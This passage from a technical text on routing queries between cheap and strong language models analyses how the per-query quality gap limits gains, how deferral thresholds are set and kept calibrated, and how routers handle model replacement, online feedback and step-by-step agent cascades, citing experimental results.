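Whether extra labels are worth buying also depends on how many queries the router will handle. In *Routing Should Pay for Itself* (2026), quadrupling the training data raised a router's performance score by 0.77 points but increased the labelling cost 4.6-fold. The number of queries needed to recover that cost rose from about 5,300 to 22,700.

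## How the quality gap between the models limits the gain

More training data helps only a little, partly because the two models limit how much a controller can gain. The usual measure of this limit is the average gap, the strong model's accuracy minus the cheap model's, but the possible gain can vary greatly between pairs with the same average gap.

### What the average gap leaves out

When both models are right, or both wrong, the query contributes equally to the two accuracies. The average gap therefore depends only on queries where one model is right and the other wrong. Let s be the share of queries that only the strong model gets right, and c the share that only the cheap model gets right. Then

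average gap = s − c.

In the running example these shares are 20% and 5%. The table compares that pair with two others. In all three, the cheap model scores 65 and the strong one 80.

| Only strong right | Only cheap right | Both right | Both wrong | Oracle's score | Oracle's deferral loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 65 | 20 | 80 | 0.224 |
| 20 | 5 | 60 | 15 | 85 | 0.178 |
| 30 | 15 | 50 | 5 | 95 | 0.087 |

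The oracle router's accuracy equals the cheap model's accuracy plus s, the share of queries that only the strong model gets right, or equivalently the strong model's accuracy plus c, the share that only the cheap model gets right. In the first pair c is zero, so a router can cost less than the strong model but can't be more accurate. In the third pair, the oracle router would beat the strong model by 15 points. At a given deferral rate, a random router scores the same with all three pairs. The oracle's lead over a random router with the same deferral rate is s × (1 − average gap), or about 13, 17 and 26 points for the three pairs.

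If the two models' errors were independent, s would be 0.80 × 0.35 = 28% and c would be 0.65 × 0.20 = 13%, so the oracle would score 93%. The models in the running example fail together more often than they would if their errors were independent, as language models typically do.

Grading one answer per query can also make the possible gain look larger than it is. Suppose a model has an even chance of being right on each of 20 of the 100 queries, and it is run twice. On average, it will answer 5 queries correctly only in the first run and 5 only in the second. The oracle can gain 5 points by choosing between the runs, but no real controller can gain anything, because the expected gain is zero on every query.

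### A lower limit on useful deferrals

The average gap equals s, the share of queries where deferring corrects a wrong answer, minus c, the share where it replaces a right answer with a wrong one. Since c cannot be negative, a 15-point gap means that deferring would correct the answer on at least 15% of queries. A similar bound holds when each model has some probability of answering a query correctly, and the gain g(x) is the difference between those probabilities. The average gap is then the average of g(x), which never exceeds 1, so at least 15% of queries must have a positive gain.

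The price of deferring weakens this guarantee. Let t be the price and D the share of queries with g(x) > t. Those queries have a gain of at most 1, and the rest have a gain of at most t, so

average gap ≤ D + (1 − D) · t, and therefore D ≥ (average gap − t) / (1 − t).

With a quality gap of 0.15 and a deferral price of 0.09, at least 6.6% of queries are worth deferring. If the gap is smaller than the price, there may be none. For example, if the strong model scores 0.08 higher on every query, deferring is never worth a price of 0.09. Even when the gap is larger than the price, which guarantees that some queries are worth deferring, the router still has to identify them.

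### Similar gaps, different results

Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, tested three pairs of small open models on multiple-choice questions in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu. The cheaper model in each pair had 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and the stronger one had 3 to 4 billion. The controller deferred the half of the queries on which the cheaper model was least confident, with confidence measured as the difference in probability between its top two options. The values of s and c below follow from the accuracies and oracle scores in the paper. The last column gives the controller's lead, in percentage points, over random deferral.

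| Test | Pair | Average gap | Only strong right | Only cheap right | Both wrong | Lead over random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Qwen3 | 25.8 | 30.7 | 4.9 | 20.6 | 4.7 |
| Reading | Gemma 3 | 32.6 | 39.3 | 6.6 | 21.7 | 2.7 |
| Reading | Llama 3.2 | 26.6 | 35.5 | 8.9 | 27.6 | 1.4 |
| Academic questions | Qwen3 | 8.5 | 15.4 | 6.9 | 63.8 | −0.2 |
| Academic questions | Gemma 3 | 10.2 | 17.9 | 7.7 | 66.3 | −1.0 |
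| Academic questions | Llama 3.2 | 8.8 | 17.9 | 9.1 | 67.3 | 1.1 |
| Topic classification | Qwen3 | 9.1 | 12.6 | 3.6 | 12.1 | 3.5 |
| Topic classification | Gemma 3 | 32.6 | 35.2 | 2.6 | 11.3 | 2.5 |
| Topic classification | Llama 3.2 | 25.9 | 30.6 | 4.8 | 12.0 | 5.6 |

The Qwen3 pair had nearly the same quality gap on academic questions as on topic classification. The controller recovered 88% of the gap on topic classification by deferring half of the queries, but it did no better than chance on the academic questions. Although the cheaper model made more errors on the academic questions that the stronger one could correct, the controller could not find them. The cheaper model was wrong 63% of the time even on the fifth of those questions where it was most confident. Its confidence had an AUROC of 0.50 for finding correctable errors on the academic questions, compared with 0.80 on topic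 classification.

The gap can also vary between kinds of query. On the academic questions, the small Llama model scored about 14% in both English and Bangla, while the larger one scored 33% in English but only 19% in Bangla. Deferring a question therefore raised expected accuracy about four times as much in English, yet the confidence rule deferred 45% of the English questions and 55% of the Bangla ones. Deferring all the English questions, which made up a quarter of the test, and no others would have raised overall accuracy by 4.7 points, compared with 2.2 for random deferral at the same rate and about 2.9 for the confidence rule. A partition controller with one group per language could have learned to favor English from a modest number of graded answers.

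### Why moderately hard queries gain most

The Rasch model, which Georg Rasch published in 1960 for analysing test results, gives a simple account of how the gain varies with difficulty. Each model has an ability θ and each query a difficulty d. The probability of a right answer depends only on the difference:

P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − d))).

A model whose ability equals a query's difficulty answers it correctly half the time. The gains below are for a strong model with ability 2 and a cheap model with ability 0.

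| Difficulty | Strong model right | Cheap model right | Gain from deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

Both models usually succeed on the easiest queries and fail on the hardest, so deferring those queries changes little. The gain is largest when a query's difficulty is halfway between the two models' abilities. If deferring must raise the probability of success by at least 0.09 to be worthwhile, the router should defer queries with difficulties between about −2.1 and 4.1. If the minimum gain is 0.30, that range shrinks to between about −0.5 and 2.5.

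Deferring a query can gain at most tanh(δ/4), where δ is the difference in ability between the two models. If the penalty for deferring is 0.09, no query is worth deferring when δ is below about 0.36, because the maximum gain is then smaller than the penalty.

A controller that defers the hardest queries first therefore ranks them incorrectly. It would defer a query of difficulty 4 before one of difficulty 1, although deferring the easier query yields more than four times the gain. Ranking queries by a confidence score that tracked difficulty perfectly would produce the same error. This ranking is correct only if nearly all the queries are easier than the midpoint between the two models' abilities.

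Wang and colleagues (see the first section) measured how the gain from deferral varies with query difficulty, using 800 queries from 17 benchmarks. They defined a query's difficulty as the share of 26 models that failed it. The strong model was Claude Opus 5 at a high reasoning setting, and the cheap one was GPT-OSS-20B at a low setting. They divided the queries into fifths by difficulty and deferred one fifth at a time. Deferring the moderately hard queries, those between the 60th and 80th percentiles, gave an overall accuracy 6.3 ± 3.0 points higher than deferring the hardest fifth. Because only a fifth of the queries were deferred each time, this is a difference of about 31 points in the average gain per deferred query. Deferring the moderately hard queries was also significantly better on every other dataset they tried except RouterBench.

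Wang and colleagues nevertheless want routers to send the hardest queries to the strong model. They argue that users would prefer the more capable model to try, even if it fails. That is reasonable if the strong model's failed attempts are more useful than the weaker model's, but then the loss should give them partial credit. The best rule would still apply, with a different measure of quality.

### Hybrid LLM and the problem of a large gap

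An early router for language models already ran into trouble with large gaps. Ding, Mallick and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid LLM*, defined the quality gap on a query as

H(x) = quality of the small model's answer − quality of the large model's answer.

H has the opposite sign from the per-query gain, so a negative H favours deferring. The measure of quality was the BART score, an automatic score of how well an answer matches a reference. The router was a 300-million-parameter text encoder trained on 10,000 queries, and a high router score meant that the small model should answer.

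Routers were trained on three kinds of label. The hard label described earlier used one answer from each model, and the soft label used ten. The third was a soft label with a margin m, which is the estimated probability that H(x) ≥ −m, so it also counts answers from the small model that are slightly worse than the large model's.

The margin was meant for pairs of models with a large quality gap. With Google's 800-million-parameter FLAN-T5 as the small model and Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 as the large one, the ten-answer label was 0 for almost 90% of queries. The router therefore had few examples of queries to keep on the small model, the same kind of imbalance that MILD addresses. The label also treated a slightly worse answer the same as a useless one, although keeping the useless answer loses much more quality.

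Ding and colleagues chose the margin m to make the labels differ as much as possible from query to query. If every label were 0 or 1, the average difference between two randomly chosen labels would be 2f(1 − f), where f is the share of ones. That is 0.18 when f is 10% and 0.50 when f is one half, so the method pushes the labels towards an even split. The router then learns which queries the small model falls least far behind on. The method only works with a graded quality score or several samples per query. If each model has one answer marked right or wrong, the quality gap H is always −1, 0 or 1, and a margin below 1 doesn't change the labels.

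The table gives the percentage drop in quality, compared with always using the large model, when the router sends 40% of queries to the small one.

| Pair | One answer each | Ten answers each | Ten answers with a margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small gap: Llama 2 7B and 13B | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Medium gap: Llama 2 13B and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.5 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| Large gap: FLAN-T5 800M and Llama 2 13B | 13.8 | 13.1 | 10.3 |

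When the quality gap was large, routers trained on the first two labels did only slightly better than choosing a model at random. The margin helped, but a 10% drop in quality is still a large loss for avoiding 40% of the calls to the stronger model.

The paper's main result, 40% fewer calls to the large model with no drop in quality, comes from the pair with the small gap. In another test, Ding and colleagues used 500 queries to set each router's threshold so that quality fell by at most 1%. On new queries, the router with the margin then sent 96% of them to the small model for the small-gap pair, 16% for the medium gap and 5% for the large one. Quality fell by 1.4%, 0.5% and 1.0% respectively. An operator who could accept the 1.4% drop therefore hardly needed the large model in the small-gap pair, whereas the large-gap pair required it for almost every query. These models are long obsolete,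 but much newer ones have shown the same pattern.

### A strong pair that leaves little to route

Wang and colleagues also built a router for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5. Gemini was only 1.6 points less accurate than Claude and cost 96% less. The router predicted each query's difficulty from the activations of an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, and deferred queries whose predicted difficulty was above a threshold. They compared it with a "difficulty oracle", which uses each query's true difficulty to defer the hardest queries first. Unlike the oracle router, the difficulty oracle has no information about which model will be right.

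The table gives the random router's accuracy at each budget and how many percentage points above or below it the other methods scored. For the column on new task types, each difficulty predictor was trained without queries from the category it was tested on.

| Cheap model | Budget per 1,000 queries | Random router | Router, familiar task types | Router, new task types | Difficulty oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
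| Gemini 3.7 Flash | $10 | 81.2% | −0.1 ± 0.3 | −0.2 ± 0.2 | −0.1 ± 0.1 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | $20 | 81.3% | −0.2 ± 0.4 | −0.7 ± 0.7 | −0.2 ± 0.2 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | $40 | 81.5% | −0.4 ± 0.8 | −0.7 ± 1.0 | +0.2 ± 0.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | $10 | 57.4% | −1.5 ± 0.5 | −0.7 ± 0.7 | −1.9 ± 0.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | $20 | 59.3% | −2.8 ± 0.8 | −1.9 ± 1.0 | −3.8 ± 0.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | $40 | 63.2% | −4.6 ± 1.3 | −0.7 ± 1.7 | −6.4 ± 1.1 |

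With Gemini as the cheap model, the router made no clear difference. Random deferral didn't help much either. Raising the budget from $10 to $40 added about 3 right answers per 1,000 queries, or roughly $10 for each. With GPT-OSS-20B as the cheap model, the same increase added 58 right answers, at about 50 cents each.

On hard queries, the 26% that at least half of the 26 models failed, Opus led Gemini by 7.2 ± 7.6 points. Taken at face value, that lead accounts for the whole 1.6-point average gap between them. Even so, deferring every hard query would be worthwhile only if avoiding one error were worth more than 0.96 / 0.072 ≈ 13 calls to Opus, compared with about 60 calls for deferring every query. The true threshold for hard queries is probably higher than 13, because their answers tend to be longer and more expensive.

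Two models can disagree often even when the average gap between them is small. If ± 7.6 is an ordinary 95% interval for paired results, its width implies that exactly one of the two models was right on about a third of the roughly 210 hard queries. Only Opus would be right on about 20% of the hard queries, and only Gemini on about 12%. An oracle router could therefore beat Opus by at least 3 points over all queries. It is unclear how much of that gain a real router could capture, because Wang and colleagues graded only one answer per model and some of the disagreement must be luck. Their router also predicted a query's general difficulty rather than which of these two models would do better on it.

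The results with GPT-OSS-20B need a different explanation, since by extrapolation from the table its gap to Opus was about 27 points. Deferring to Opus could have helped a lot, but the router with perfect knowledge of difficulty did worst because it deferred the hardest queries first. The gain on those queries was low, and their long answers made each deferral expensive, so the budget covered fewer of them.

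Deferring the fifth of queries with the shortest expected answers gave 59.5% accuracy for $1.03 per 1,000 queries. The random router needed about $20 to match that accuracy. Wang and colleagues call this "accuracy hacking" because the router uses the strong model where it is cheapest rather than where the user most needs it. But if every right answer is worth the same, this is close to the best rule for a budget set in dollars. A real router would save less because it would have to predict answer lengths, which the experiment took as averages over all 26 models.

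### Would a third model help?

When two models leave little to route, adding more may not help much. Wang and colleagues tested this under very favourable conditions, with perfect knowledge of difficulty and with models and thresholds chosen on the test queries themselves. Even then, the best two-model router was never more than one point below the best router of any size. Few of the 26 models offered the best accuracy for their price, so a model with middling price and ability was seldom useful.

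A larger pool could still help if its models had different specialities. Wang and colleagues tested for this by adding up to eight dimensions to the Rasch model, along which models could be good at different things. This reduced the average prediction error (negative log-likelihood) only slightly, from 0.27 to 0.24. Older models seem to have differed more. On SPROUT, a dataset with 13 of them, choosing a model by the source of the question beat choosing by difficulty. *LLMRouterBench* also found that different models led in mathematics and in code, although adding more models brought diminishing returns.

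The oracle's score is a poor predictor of how accurate a larger pool will be. Adding a model never lowers the score, and raises it whenever the new model is the only one that is right. *OrchSLM* (2026), which combines answers from up to seven small models, found that the oracle's score kept rising as the pool grew, while actual accuracy typically peaked at three or four models. The extra models sometimes gave the right answer, but they also added support for wrong ones.

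### Why both extremes can favour a fixed choice

For a single pair, s and c show how much the oracle router saves compared with each fixed choice. With t again the price of deferring, and less than 1:

saving over always cheap = s · (1 − t)

saving over always strong = c + (1 − s) · t.

The saving over the better fixed choice is the smaller of the two. In the running example they are 0.182 and 0.122. The formulas give very different results for other pairs at the same price of 0.09:

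| Only strong right | Only cheap right | Average gap | Saving over always cheap | Saving over always strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 1 point | 0.018 | 0.098 |
| 90% | 0% | 90 points | 0.819 | 0.009 |
| 30% | 29% | 1 point | 0.273 | 0.353 |

Always using the cheap model comes within 0.018 of perfection in the first row, and always using the strong model comes within 0.009 in the second. A real controller's mistakes could easily outweigh the small gain available. The SMS-Spam messages in the previous section are an example.

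The third row shows that a tiny quality gap favours always using the same model only if the models also rarely disagree, or if the controller can't predict which one will be right when they do. The Gemini and Opus pair seems closer to the second case.

*ECVL-ROUTER* (2025), a router for questions about images, saved little when its small model was too weak. It worked well with a reasonably strong small model of about 1 billion parameters, but with a 0.2-billion-parameter model it sent the vast majority of queries to the large model. That may well have been the right decision for such a pair. *LLMRank* (2025) reports that many routers send most queries to the single best model at a given cost, and treats this as a failure to adapt. Whether it is a failure depends on the pair of models, so before trying to fix it, an operator should compare the router's loss with the loss from sending every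 query to whichever single model does better.

### When one of the models is replaced

A router learns the gain for a particular pair of models, and new models often change that gain. According to *Evaluating Small Language Models for Front-Door Routing*, new releases make earlier routing setups suboptimal within months.

Suppose an operator replaces the cheap model of ability 0 with one of ability 1 and keeps the strong model of ability 2. Under the Rasch model, the largest gain from deferring falls from 0.46 to 0.24, and the difficulty at which it occurs rises from 1 to 1.5.

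| Difficulty | Gain with the old cheap model | Gain with the new cheap model |
|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| 2.5 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

At a price of 0.09, the old controller keeps deferring queries of difficulty −1.5, although the new cheap model handles them well enough. Raising the threshold would stop that, but it would not correct the ranking. The old controller still ranks queries of difficulty 0 above those of difficulty 2.5 for deferral, even though deferring the harder queries gains more with the new cheap model.

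Replacing the strong model with a better one causes the opposite error. If the strong model's ability rises from 2 to 3 while the cheap model's stays at 0, queries with difficulties between about 4.1 and 5.3 become worth deferring. The old controller would leave them with the cheap model, because the previous strong model usually failed on them too.

Ding and colleagues tested their routers on model pairs other than the ones used in training, and found that the results depended on how closely the quality gaps of the two pairs correlated across queries. With a correlation of 0.76, the routers could send 20% of queries to the small model with a drop in quality of at most 1.6%, and 40% with a drop of at most 4.1%. Performance was worse at a correlation of 0.55, and worse still at 0.06. Ding and colleagues suggest measuring this correlation on a sample before reusing a router. This is a sensible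 check of whether the router will still rank queries correctly, but it cannot detect a uniform change in the quality gap. If the new small model were better than the old one by the same amount on every query, with the large model unchanged, the correlation would be perfect but the old threshold would defer too often.

*LLMRank* notes that many existing routers need complete retraining when a new model is added. With a plug-in estimator, however, the operator can keep the predictor for the unchanged model and train only the one for the new model.

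Choosing a better pair of models can also matter more than improving the controller. Figures from Wang and colleagues imply that, at a budget of about $9.50 per 1,000 queries, choosing at random between OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol would score 77.6%, while choosing at random between Gemini 3.7 Flash and Opus 5 would score 81.2%. OpenAI released its two models on July 9, 2026, and Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on August 13.

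## Setting the threshold and keeping it right

A trained controller scores each query, but the operator still has to choose the cut-off above which queries go to the strong model. As derived earlier, the best rule uses a single cut-off on the estimated gain. To set it, the operator needs a sample of held-out queries, which were not used in training. A controller that has partly memorised its training queries gives them more extreme scores than it gives new ones, so a cut-off chosen on them would not suit new queries.

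### Meeting a budget

An operator can set the cut-off without graded answers. Suppose the operator has 1,000 held-out queries and can defer 20% of traffic. The controller scores all 1,000, and the operator sorts them from highest to lowest and places the cut-off between the 200th and 201st scores. If those are 0.143 and 0.141, a cut-off of 0.142 works, and the controller will defer every new query that scores above it.

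The deferral rate in use will differ somewhat from 20%, because the sample does not match later traffic exactly. If new queries come from the same source and scores rarely tie, the standard deviation of the long-run rate is about

√(0.20 × 0.80 / 1,000) = 1.3 percentage points,

whatever the distribution of the scores.

| Held-out queries | Standard deviation of the long-run rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
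| 100 | 4.0 points | 12–28% |
| 1,000 | 1.3 points | 17.5–22.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.4 points | 19.2–20.8% |

Each batch of traffic adds its own variation, so the standard deviation for the next 1,000 queries is 1.8 points instead of 1.3. An operator who must not overspend can leave a margin below the budget. Placing the cut-off after about the 180th query gives roughly a 95% chance that the long-run rate stays at or below 20%.

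When the deferral rate drifts from its target, spending changes more than accuracy, because the queries near the cut-off gain the least of those deferred. At the running example's prices, and with a gain of 0.20 at the cut-off, deferring 22.5% of queries instead of 20% raises spending by 8% and accuracy by half a percentage point.

### Meeting a limit on errors

To keep errors within a limit, the operator needs graded answers from both models on a set of held-out queries. The operator replays these queries at each possible threshold and counts the errors the system would have made. Charalampakos and colleagues study a cascade that defers when the cheap model's confidence is below the threshold. They prove that the lowest threshold that meets the limit is also the cheapest.

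If the strong model is always right, a higher threshold means fewer errors and more computation. If the strong model also makes mistakes, errors can fall and then rise again as the threshold goes up, so the acceptable thresholds may form several separate ranges. The lowest acceptable threshold still uses the least computation, because computation never falls as deferrals increase. In one test, on English-to-German translation, the larger Gemma 3 model did worse than the smaller one, and the method kept essentially every sentence on the smaller model, saving 97% of the computation.

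Sampling error is a bigger problem here than with a budget. Suppose the limit is a 25% error rate. With 1,000 graded queries, the measured rate has a standard error of 1.4 points, so a threshold that only just passes on the sample has about a 50% chance of exceeding the limit in use. To be 95% sure of meeting the limit, the operator should require a measured rate of about 22.7%. If each deferral near the cut-off lowers the chance of error by 0.20, meeting this stricter target requires deferring another 11% of all queries. With 10,000 graded queries, the extra deferrals would be under 4%.

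### Separate thresholds for separate classes

When the cheap model sorts inputs into classes, the same confidence score can correspond to different accuracy for different labels. Suppose the cheap model labels 1,000 customer messages as billing questions or complaints, and the strong model is right 92% of the time on both.

| Cheap model's label | Its confidence | Messages | Cheap model right | Gain from deferring |
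|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | Above 0.9 | 300 | 98% | −0.06 |
| Billing | 0.7 to 0.9 | 100 | 94% | −0.02 |
| Billing | Below 0.7 | 100 | 80% | 0.12 |
| Complaint | Above 0.9 | 300 | 90% | 0.02 |
| Complaint | 0.7 to 0.9 | 100 | 70% | 0.22 |
| Complaint | Below 0.7 | 100 | 50% | 0.42 |

With a budget of 200 deferrals, a single threshold of 0.7 defers the lowest-confidence complaints and billing questions and gains 12 + 42 = 54 right answers. Using the same 200 deferrals only on complaints, with a threshold of 0.9, gains 22 + 42 = 64.

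Charalampakos and colleagues use the same kind of exchange between classes to prove the earlier rule that the gain at the cut-off should be equal in every partly deferred class.

Separate thresholds for each class help when the relation between the cheaper model's confidence and the gain from deferring differs by class, either because the cheaper model is overconfident about some labels or because the stronger model is better at some of them. If the relation is the same for every class, one threshold is enough, and estimating separate ones only adds noise. With 20 classes, 1,000 held-out queries leave about 50 per class, so the standard error of the cheaper model's measured accuracy in each class is at most about 7 points.

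In tests with two Gemma 3 models, setting a separate threshold for each class matched the larger model's accuracy on both news topics (78%) and emotions (56%), while saving 16% and 68% of the computation. A FrugalGPT-style cascade saved slightly less and scored 70% and 49%. However, the main comparison did not include a single threshold applied to the same confidence scores, so it does not show how much separate thresholds helped.

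### When queries or models drift

All of these settings depend on new queries resembling the sample. The operator can easily check for a mismatch by watching the deferral rate. With the 1,000-query calibration above, a batch of 1,000 new queries should rarely have a rate outside 16–24%. If one does, the operator can sort recent scores and set a new cut-off.

A steady deferral rate is weak evidence that the threshold is still right, though. If a provider updates the cheap model, the gain from deferring changes while a router's scores stay the same. That change can be detected only from the models' results, and a live system produces a result only from the model the router chose.

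*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) studies a controller that keeps learning under this restriction. On each query it either predicts a label itself or defers to one of the experts available at that moment, and then learns only whether the chosen option was right and what it cost. It usually takes the option with the highest score, but on query t it picks at random with probability 1 / t^(1/3), capped at one half, to keep gathering evidence about the options it does not favour. That comes to about 15,000 random picks in the first million queries. The controller corrects for uneven sampling by dividing each result by the probability of the choice, as in the earlier section on logs.

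The guarantee limits the controller's regret, which is its total loss minus that of the best fixed rule in its family, chosen with hindsight. After T queries, expected regret is at most a constant times T^(2/3). The bound on average excess loss per query therefore shrinks towards zero, but halving it takes eight times as many queries. The result also requires that a single linear rule minimise the expected surrogate loss on every query, which is a strong assumption for real traffic.

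Dang and colleagues prove a faster rate, √T, under the further condition that one option accounts for nearly all of the total score on every query. A label's score is its probability, and an expert's score is 1 minus its expected cost. Because the label probabilities sum to 1, an expert can never account for more than half of the total. A label can account for nearly all of it only if every available expert is almost useless, so the faster rate covers only streams in which no expert is worth deferring to.

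Matching the best fixed rule is also a modest goal when models drift. If the strong model is better in the first half of a stream and the cheaper one is better in the second, a rule that cannot distinguish the halves does badly, and a controller that only matches it may do badly too. The theory allows time as an input, which helps if a linear rule can use it.

The hardest experiment used 100,000 news stories in four classes. Three simulated experts were each accurate on two classes and guessed on the other two, and their areas of expertise and availability changed as the stories arrived. The controller mostly consulted experts who were right, and its accuracy rose over time. However, the controller used a different update rule from the one in the proofs, and none of the experts was a language model.

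### Correcting an answer after buying it

Deferral normally means using the strong model's answer unchanged. In *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) let the controller adjust the answer after receiving it, which makes some inaccurate experts worth consulting. For example, a free weather forecast might have an average squared error of 4. An expert's forecast is consistently about 3 degrees too high, has a remaining random squared error of 1, and carries a fee of 0.5 on the same scale. Used unchanged, its total is 9 + 1 + 0.5 = 10.5, which is worse than the free forecast. Subtracting the 3 degrees reduces the total to 1.5, which is better.

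The controller has to learn the correction from answers it has requested. After learning to subtract only 1 degree, it still calculates a cost of 4 + 1 + 0.5 = 5.5 and may stop requesting answers before it learns the rest. To account for this, Montreuil and colleagues prove a limit on the total loss that unfinished corrections can cause, and use it to decide how much weight their method gives early results. The method also limits the weight of results from unfamiliar situations and favours experts whose corrected cost could still turn out to be low.

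Regret against a controller given the best expert and correction in advance grows at most like √T · log T. The proof assumes that the true outcome appears after every query, even if the controller consulted no expert, and that linear models describe both the risks and the best corrections.

On four streams of numerical forecasts, the method's total cost was 2–7% below that of the best of seven rivals, all of which used answers without correcting them. Most of that advantage seems to come from the correction. When the researchers added the same correction to two other routers, their own router beat both on only one stream and tied with one of them on the other three. The correction should also work for language models that return a number, such as a probability or a grade, but it is much less clear how to correct a paragraph of text this way.

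### Adding a model without retraining

Replacing a model changes the gain on many queries, as the previous section showed, and retraining the router for each release is expensive. Jitkrittum and colleagues avoid this retraining in their work on universal model routing by describing each model by its error rates on groups of prompts. They first cluster a large set of ungraded prompts, then test each new model on a small graded set to measure its error rate in each cluster. Routing then works as in the k-means partitions described earlier.

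For a single pair, replacing the cheap model might look like this, at a price of 0.09 for deferring:

| Cluster | Strong model's errors | Old cheap model's errors | New cheap model's errors | Decision before | Decision after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 10% | 45% | 15% | Defer | Keep |
| Legal questions | 25% | 50% | 45% | Defer | Defer |
| Small talk | 5% | 8% | 6% | Keep | Keep |

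The update only involves counting errors, but the deferral rate will change, so an operator with a fixed budget has to reset the cut-off. The method's accuracy depends on the clusters. Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that the method's excess error is small if a model's error rate on each query is close to the model's average for that query's cluster.

In a test with 112 models, the router was built using two thirds of them and then routed among the rest. It almost matched a router trained on results from all the models. A nearest-neighbour router did worse because it could use only the small set of graded prompts, while clustering also uses the ungraded ones.

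A change in the queries was harder to handle. Jitkrittum and colleagues built routers from Chatbot Arena prompts and tested them on benchmark questions. The highest accuracy at any budget was 51.9% for a router that ignored the query, 54.5% for one that clustered queries by their embeddings, and 55.8% for one that clustered them by seven of the yes-or-no attributes mentioned earlier. Only the last matched the most accurate single model, and it cost only 3% less.

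### Learning from running the code

Programming suits routers that learn in use, because the system can run the code a model writes. *Agent-as-a-Router* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses this to choose among eight models. After each task, the router runs the chosen model's code in a sandbox, scores it with automatic checks that do not use the benchmark's hidden tests, and stores the score and cost. For the next task, it looks up the ten most similar past tasks. A fine-tuned model with 0.8 billion parameters and a set of fixed rules then vote on which model to use.

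The table gives average scores in percent. The agentic tasks, which involve several steps of editing and debugging, were absent from the training data.

| Router | Single-turn coding | Agentic tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Full system with feedback | 50.0 | 62.5 |
| Online linear method (LinUCB) | 46.8 | 49.8 |
| Fine-tuned small model alone | 46.4 | 55.4 |
| Nearest neighbours in fixed records | 47.2 | 14.3 |
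| Always Claude Opus 4.6 | 43.8 | 57.1 |
| Random choice | 38.8 | 31.3 |

On single-turn coding, the full system scored 2.5 points higher than the best router without feedback, which picks one model per task category. Based on Zhou and colleagues' figures, the full system cost about $13 for the whole test, compared with $34 for Opus and under $8 for the nearest-neighbour router. Comparing the full system with the small model alone overstates what feedback contributed, because the full system also has the fixed rules and a table of the best model per category.

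The agentic result is less certain. Working back from the percentages gives about 112 scored tasks, so the router's lead over Opus is six tasks and could be chance. GPT-5.4, one of the eight models in the pool, solved 75% of the same tasks when it was later run alone, so using it for every task would have beaten the router. Still, the routers with fixed records or simple trained classifiers did worse than random choice on these unfamiliar tasks, while those that kept learning did not.

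### Deferring single steps of a long task

An agent works through a task in many steps, and a controller can choose a model for each one. *ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii et al., 2026) tested a cascade that does this. At each step, the cheaper model reasons about the situation and then proposes an action. If the cheaper model is too uncertain about the action, the stronger model reads the full history, reasons afresh and acts instead.

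The signal uses only the action's token probabilities, because those of the reasoning text were less informative. On 2,411 steps that GPT-5.2 graded, three simple measures had AUROCs of 0.68–0.71 when computed on the action and 0.60–0.68 when computed on the reasoning.

To set the cut-off, Piatrashyn and colleagues ran the cheap model alone through 100 episodes of ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. They chose the value at which an average of five steps per episode would have gone to the strong model. In use, the average was only 2.9–3.7, depending on the measure and the models. Sampling error in the 100 episodes would explain a gap of perhaps half a call. The cheap model grows more uncertain as it gets stuck, and a good action from the strong model prevents some of those later steps, which probably explains the rest. Calibrating with deferral switched on would avoid the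 problem but would require some calls to the strong model.

The table shows results for 400 ALFWorld episodes, with an 80-billion-parameter Qwen3 as the cheap model and GPT-5.2 as the strong one. The uncertainty measure is the average token log-probability.

| Arrangement | Success rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap model alone | 68.3 ± 2.5% | $9.22 |
| Deferring random steps | 77.0 ± 2.6% | $14.15 |
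| Deferring uncertain steps | 80.8 ± 1.1% | $16.25 |
| Strong model alone | 78.3 ± 1.9% | About $45 |

The cascade matched the strong model while calling it about 15% as often. But random deferral achieved most of the improvement, and the remaining 3.8 points could be due to chance for this pair of models. Deferring uncertain steps also beat random deferral in the other pairings, though. On MiniGrid, a puzzle with a key and a locked door, the same two models solved 95% of episodes when uncertain steps were deferred and 93% when random steps were. The strong model alone solved 99%.

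Errors matter more in such tasks because each action changes the situation for every later step. An agent that drops an object in the wrong room at step 2 has to notice and undo the mistake, and its history now contains a misleading record. If the mistake is irreversible, every later call is wasted. The gain from deferring a step is therefore the change in the chance of finishing the whole task, which can be large even when the step looks easy. Uncertainty about the current action does not measure this gain. In ALFWorld, it triggered most of the calls to the stronger model late in an episode, when the agent may already have made a damaging mistake.

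### What switching costs

Switching models in the middle of a task also loses cached computation. A model computes internal values for every token it reads, and a provider can store them so that the next call processes only the new text. Providers typically charge less for the stored part. These values depend on the model's weights, so the strong model cannot use the cheap model's and has to process the whole history.

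Suppose a history has reached 20,000 tokens, 500 of them new, and each step produces 300 tokens of output. Take the Haiku 5.5 and Opus 5.5 prices from the first section, and assume that stored text costs a tenth of the normal input price. A step then costs:

| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Haiku, with its history stored | 0.04 cents |
| Opus, with its history stored | 1.6 cents |
| Opus, reading the whole history afresh | 8.6 cents |

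A cascade that switches to Opus for scattered steps pays the last price each time, so it saves money only if it defers fewer than about 18% of steps. Without caching, Opus would cost 8.6 cents at every step, and the cascade would save money at almost any deferral rate. The loss is smaller if Opus was called recently, because some of its history may still be cached.

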